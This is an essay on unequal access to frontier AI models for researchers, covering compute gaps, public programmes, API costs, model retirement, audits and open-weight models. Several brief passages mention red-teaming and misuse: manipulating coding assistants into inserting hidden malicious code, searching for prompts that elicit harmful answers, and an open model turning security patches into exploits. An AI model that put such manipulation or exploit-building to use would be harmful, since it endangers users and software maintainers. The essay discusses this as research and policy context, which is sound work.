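New customers are not allowed to get around OpenAI's rate limits by opening more accounts, because its education terms forbid bypassing the limits and its business contract bans trade in the keys that identify API customers.

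The companies promise very little about continued access. Under its older business contract, OpenAI could suspend a customer if the law required it or to prevent a credible risk of harm, and said it would make reasonable efforts to give notice. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic can suspend access without being liable for the interruption. Under its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, OpenAI doesn't promise that preview or early-access services will be available.

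### When money isn't enough

For most of the API's history, a customer in a supported country who paid and followed the rules could use the best model on sale. In 2026 this stopped being true in several ways.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's announcement, but they are sold on different terms. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A novelist loses nothing by using Fable, but a biologist whose legitimate questions trigger its safeguards can't remove them by paying more and has to persuade Anthropic that the work is genuine.

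This is close to what Shevlane proposed, with access that depends on who is asking and what they want to do. It also seems better than withholding the model from everyone. But Anthropic's terms for such programmes let it suspend, change or end a participant's access with only whatever notice the programme's own rules provide, so a research group that plans a three-year project around a restricted model is taking a considerable risk.

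Governments have also begun to decide when companies can sell a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

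An executive order from the same month had called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its two best products for almost three weeks is unlikely to treat a government request as optional.

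The June withdrawal was worse for customers than a delayed release, because some of them must have been relying on Anthropic's two models when they disappeared, and nobody can build a business on a model that hasn't come out yet. These customers had done nothing wrong, and a larger budget or a good record would not have helped them. Those who had tested their prompts on a second company's model could keep working.

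The episode is also relevant to the proposal to let regulators manage access. A government can be fairer than a company because it doesn't sell a rival product and should answer to voters, but it can also act suddenly and explain little. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials declined to say how the new framework worked. Moving decisions to regulators would help researchers only if the regulators published their criteria and allowed appeals.

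Some models never reach customers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it hadn't released. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Mathematicians outside OpenAI could read the results but couldn't give the model their own problems.

A company may withhold a model because it hasn't finished testing it, because it lacks the chips to serve millions of people, or because it would rather use the model for its own research. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies. Sometimes the restriction is temporary. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index in October 2026, only selected users could try it. Similarly, only OpenAI's partners could use the full GPT-2 in the summer of 2019.

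## Which researchers can use the largest models, and for what work?

A mathematician who wants to study how OpenAI's unreleased model found its proofs has to wait until the company releases it. Most research on language models is less demanding. What it costs, and who can do it, depends on what the researcher needs to do with the model:

| Kind of research | Who can do it in late 2026 | Rough cost |
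|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | A few companies | $100 million or more for the final run, and over $1 billion for the chips |
| Altering a large model | Its owner's staff and some paying customers, or anyone if it is open-weight | $1 to $100 for a small fine-tuning job with LoRA |
| Inspecting its internals | Its owner's staff, or anyone if it is open-weight | $2 to $16 an hour for one to eight rented chips |
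| Querying it | Almost anyone the company accepts as a customer | From a fraction of a cent for a question to hundreds of dollars for a long agent task |

### How universities fell behind

In 2012 a deep learning program trained on graphics chips won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and AI researchers soon switched to the same approach. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied who gained from the switch, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. To estimate what would have happened without the switch, they built a comparison from conferences in other parts of computer science, which deep learning had barely affected.

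Large technology companies published about 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than predicted from the comparison. Universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more than predicted. Those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer than predicted, and those ranked 301 to 500 five fewer.

Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of this to unequal computing power, because the companies' papers focused most on deep learning. It is hard to say how large a part, because the companies also had private data and had hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

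The gap is widest in training. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* looked at models that were in the top quarter for training compute when they were released. University laboratories produced about 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies working alone built 16 and universities working alone built one.

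According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), companies produced 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 and universities produced one. Epoch AI chooses the models on this list by hand, so it isn't a complete count, but no plausible change in the selection would close a gap that large.

As a result, outsiders see less of how models work. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* examined 94 conference papers that presented new models. About 81 per cent of the purely academic teams published their code, and the estimated rate for purely industrial teams was about 32 percentage points lower.

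### What fits on a university's computers

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what chips they could use. They could typically use one to eight chips for days at a time, or sometimes for weeks. Some waited two or three days for access. One professor's college had no cluster, only four gaming cards in a desktop computer.

Few could rent more computing power, since 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Universities also have a reason to prefer buying, because a machine with eight A100s, the generation of Nvidia chip before the H100, cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

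The survey was small and spread by word of mouth and social media, but the team also measured how long such machines take to train models. Training Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, originally took three days on 64 chips. With default software settings, it would take 41 days on four A100s. The team tried combinations of known methods for saving time and memory, and cut this to 18 days. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 32 days on eight H100s.

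That is well-equipped for a university. Here is how long the same eight chips would take to do 10²⁶ operations, at the speed assumed for an H100 earlier:

- 8 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second
- 10²⁶ / (3.2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 990 years

They could train GPT-3 in about three years.

Academics mostly work on models that somebody else trained. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the papers that eight leading AI conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The share about large pretrained models rose from 2 to 35 per cent. Academics led 4,851 of these papers and company researchers led 1,425. The median paper used four chips, and only 13 per cent were about pretraining. Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most commonly studied.

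Universities still produce most of the published research, but these figures understate the gap. Few papers reported the number of chips used, and when Hao and colleagues asked authors directly, 46 per cent of those they could check had used more than their paper stated. Companies also have little reason to describe their largest training runs at a conference.

Scientists in other fields use models that are much smaller still. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) analysed half a million papers that cite pretrained models. In 2015 the average model that scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average new model. By 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one in scientific use. Nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, and in every field the typical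 model was at least three years old.

Trišović and colleagues suspect that cost and technical difficulty hold scientists back. This is probably true of some, but image-processing models accounted for 62 per cent of the use they found. A biologist who wants to count cells in a photograph may need only a small model from 2015.

Querying models has spread quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. In biology, 17 per cent of preprints acknowledge a language model. These authors mostly needed an account rather than a computing cluster. But company researchers can query far more. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

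### How much do public programmes provide?

The main American attempt to narrow the gap is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers free time on supercomputers at universities and government laboratories, along with resources that companies donate.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, estimated that the pilot's first machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, but scientists in other fields were already using most of them. The time set aside for AI projects came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 3 per cent of one 10²⁶ training run. Many projects had to share that time, and the total would be lower if the chips ran below full speed. One supercomputer, Summit, supplied seven-eighths of the capacity, and its operators expected to shut it down that October.

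Company gifts help on a similar scale. NSF announced that Voltage Park, which rents out chips, would give NAIRR a million hours on H100 chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million H100-hours. According to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. If they had divided the gift equally, each would have had eight chips for about six days, worth about $2,200.

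That would still make a real difference to the academics in Khandelwal's survey. One NAIRR project, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, tested whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. This kind of work needs some computing, but far less than training a frontier model. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* recommends that public programmes favour research that companies are likely to neglect, such as safety or models for neglected tropical diseases. That seems a better use of a small budget than trying to build a public rival to Claude.

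In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The money pays for a national portal, training and support. In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute cost that much about every eight hours.

NAIRR also offers credits for the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide for staff at a Californian university. Researchers can use the credits to query the models but not to inspect them, and each company's usual terms still apply.

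Some universities and countries have gone further on their own. The University of Utah's high-performance computing centre (CHPC) describes a cluster with 264 of Nvidia's H200 chips. If they ran at the H100's speed, these chips could train GPT-3 in about five weeks, but a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them 30 years. Switzerland was planning a system with 10,000 H100s for all its universities, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. It could finish a 10²⁶ run in nine and a half months if it were used for nothing else. A public programme can therefore get near the frontier, but only by giving one model computing time that could have supported hundreds of projects.

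### A budget for 1,000 agent tasks

For researchers who only need to query a model, the bill depends a great deal on how they design the study. Suppose a group has 1,000 office tasks and wants to know how many of them Claude Fable 5.2 can complete as an agent. As with the agent priced earlier, each task takes 50 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history. The agent writes 130 tokens a step. With caching, one task costs:

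- new input: 50,000 tokens × $8 per million = $0.40
- rereading stored history: 1,225,000 tokens × $0.20 per million = $0.245
- output: 6,500 tokens × $40 per million = $0.26
- total: $0.905, or $905 for 1,000 tasks

This assumes that storing the history costs no more than ordinary input. The next table changes one thing at a time:

| Design | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $905 | $10,460 |
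| Agent also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at each step | $2,905 | $12,460 |
| Tasks take 100 steps instead of 50 | $2,310 | $40,900 |
| Five attempts at each task | $4,525 | $52,300 |
| Every run continues to 10 million tokens | $3,840 | $80,800 |
| Every run continues to 50 million tokens | $14,100 | $402,000 |

Caching matters most, and the group can use it without compromising its research. Software that puts the current time at the top of every prompt would prevent caching and multiply the basic bill by more than eleven.

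After that, the biggest decisions are how many times to attempt each task and when to stop the agent. Failures are expensive because an agent that can't solve a task may keep trying until it reaches the limit. If 600 tasks succeed in 50 steps each and the other 400 run to 10 million tokens each, the study costs about $2,080 with caching, and the failures account for three-quarters of that.

Setting a lower token limit saves money but can change the result. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the same model could do much longer tasks when it was allowed to use more tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress over the past year looked about 60 per cent faster at a limit of 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A group that can afford only the low limit might report in good faith that a model can't do a task, when it could with more tokens.

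AISI recommends reporting results at several token limits. The group needn't pay for separate runs at each limit. If it sets one high limit, doesn't tell the agent what it is, and records how many tokens each success took, it can work out afterwards how the agent would have scored at lower limits.

The group could also use fewer tasks. If the agent succeeds about half the time, 1,000 tasks give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, while 250 tasks give about 6 points at a quarter of the price. That is precise enough to distinguish a success rate of 20 per cent from one of 60 per cent, but not to compare two similar models.

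Someone also has to check what the agent did. At five minutes a task and $20 an hour, this costs about $1,670, nearly twice the basic bill for the model. Most university groups can afford a study like this if the tasks are fairly short, but they may not be able to afford to compare several frontier models on tasks that would take a person a week.

### Experiments that nobody can repeat

A cheap experiment on a closed model may be impossible to repeat later. OpenAI's retirement schedule shows how long outsiders had to study some of its best-known models:

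| Model | Version released | Shutdown | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | under 5 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |

A doctoral student who built a thesis around GPT-5 when it came out will lose access to the model long before finishing. GPT-4.5 was important in the argument about whether pretraining had stopped working, but it has been unavailable for over a year, so researchers can't use it to test new ideas. OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 as a preview, and the company can withdraw previews with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who need a retired model, but few academics could justify paying for that just to check an old result.

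A model can also change while a study is under way. OpenAI gives its models dated names, which refer to one version, and general names such as "gpt-4-turbo", which refer to whichever version it has chosen. A researcher who uses the general name could collect some of the data from one version and the rest from another. The dated name is safer, but the researcher still has to trust the company not to change the filters and other software around the model.

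If researchers keep every prompt and answer, other people can check the analysis, although they can't rerun the experiment or try it with better prompts.

Closed training data can also keep outsiders from knowing whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. OpenAI could search GPT-3's training text for leaked test questions and estimate their effect on its scores, but outsiders can't do this for most current models. Stanford HAI reports that the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 released no training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their largest models. According to a commentary from Fudan University, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, has fallen from 58 to 40.

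Researchers can write new test questions, as Ghosh and colleagues did by inventing languages. But new questions are expensive to write, and they are no longer entirely private once a researcher has sent them to an API.

### Testing a model from the outside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that these limits matter most when checking whether a model is safe. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs, which is all an API normally allows. White-box access adds the parameters and the calculations inside the model. They also wanted "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

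Black-box testing can prove that a model sometimes behaves badly, but it is poor at showing that the model never does, because the auditor may not have tried the right prompt. An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, which finds failures much faster than guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use.

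Companies have good reason to be careful about sharing a model's parameters, since anyone who copied them would have the whole model. Casper and colleagues replied that auditors could work through a special interface or on the company's premises. Both options are technically plausible, but someone has to pay to build the tools and supervise the auditors.

Access has since improved somewhat. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 relied on internal data of the outside-the-box kind, though with heavy redactions. For academics, NSF is funding the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which will let American researchers study the internal computations of large models on a shared supercomputer. They won't have to run the models themselves, but the project doesn't give them access to the internals of Claude or GPT-6.

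Even black-box testing can look exactly like misuse, because a researcher who wants to know whether a model will help write malware has to ask it to. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warned that the threat of losing an account or being sued was discouraging this work. They asked companies to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly. They also asked companies to promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, with an independent body such as a university helping to decide who qualifies.

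Account suspensions are the harder problem, because a change in copyright law wouldn't reverse them. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for this kind of research, partly because it thought the main obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms.

Vetted programmes such as the one for Claude Mythos 5.2 let some specialists ask questions that would trigger the safeguards for ordinary customers, but the company chooses the specialists. Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect researchers whom a company might prefer not to invite, including those who had published work that embarrassed it.

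### Do open-weight models solve the problem?

Someone who downloads a model can keep it unchanged for as long as they like, inspect it, fine-tune it and ask it anything, but they have to accept a somewhat weaker model. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

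In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged frontier models in cybersecurity by six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from an earlier range of six to ten. The two groups ran separate analyses, so their rough agreement gives some support to both estimates.

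Six months is a short time in most research. A study that takes a year to publish will describe a model at least a year old, whether open or closed. The lag hardly matters to someone studying how models learn grammar, but someone advising a government on what hackers can do this month has to test the closed models as well.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the largest open-weight models. Each server in Utah's cluster has eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory apiece, which together can just about hold a trillion parameters at one byte each. Most of the academics in Khandelwal's survey had far less hardware than this, and 41 per cent couldn't connect several machines to make up the difference.

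Smaller models are easier to run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. This estimate relies on test scores, which tend to overstate small models' abilities. A researcher who wants to query a large open-weight model can also pay someone else to run it. The 1,000 office tasks would cost about $1,700 on DeepSeek V4 Pro at its peak price, without caching.

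Researchers who download a model's parameters still can't see what it learned from unless its developer also publishes the training data, as the non-profit Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. This makes OLMo a much better choice for a study of memorisation than a stronger model with secret data. Stanford HAI says that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

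Academics who rely on open-weight models still depend on the companies that release them. After Google published BERT, the number of papers about it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Google's decision to publish influenced what researchers across the field worked on. If developers stopped releasing strong models, researchers could keep using the old ones, but these would fall further behind the newest models every month.

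The risk of misuse, which AISI calls "persistent and irreversible", is also a serious argument against releasing the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Outsiders could run this experiment because the model was open, which means criminals could do the same.

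### Does important research need the largest models?

The compute gap may matter less than the figures suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected DeepMind's scaling formula using a published chart, and Baherwani and colleagues studied how abilities appear suddenly in tiny models. Of the papers in Hao's sample that reported how many chips they used, half used four or fewer. Having less compute may even help academics if it pushes them towards questions that a company racing to improve its products wouldn't ask.

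Some questions can only be studied in large models. The smallest GPT-3 models almost never got three-digit addition right, so researchers could not have used them to learn how language models do it. Some training methods also help only large models. A researcher who finds something in a small model often needs at least one large model to check whether it holds there too.

Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what happens when few people can run the experiments. In 2021, OpenAI attributed much of the success of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to a particular way of measuring its errors. More careful comparisons showed that this method contributed less than OpenAI had said, but they took three years to appear, and in the meantime other researchers built on the original explanation.

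Trišović and colleagues found that, among papers published since 2020, those using a model with ten times as many parameters had 1.2 times as many citations and appeared in somewhat more prominent journals. Hao and colleagues also found that more computing power was associated with more citations. I wouldn't put much weight on either result. Well-funded groups have better-known professors and more staff as well as more chips, and papers about the latest models attract attention regardless of their quality.

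The examples of excellent work on small computers have their own bias, because they come from people who found a question they could afford to answer. Most of the academics in Khandelwal's survey said that some experiments they wanted to run were too expensive, and nobody knows how good those experiments would have been. NAIRR could get a rough answer by giving extra computing time to a random selection of its good applicants and comparing their work with that of its other good applicants a few years later.
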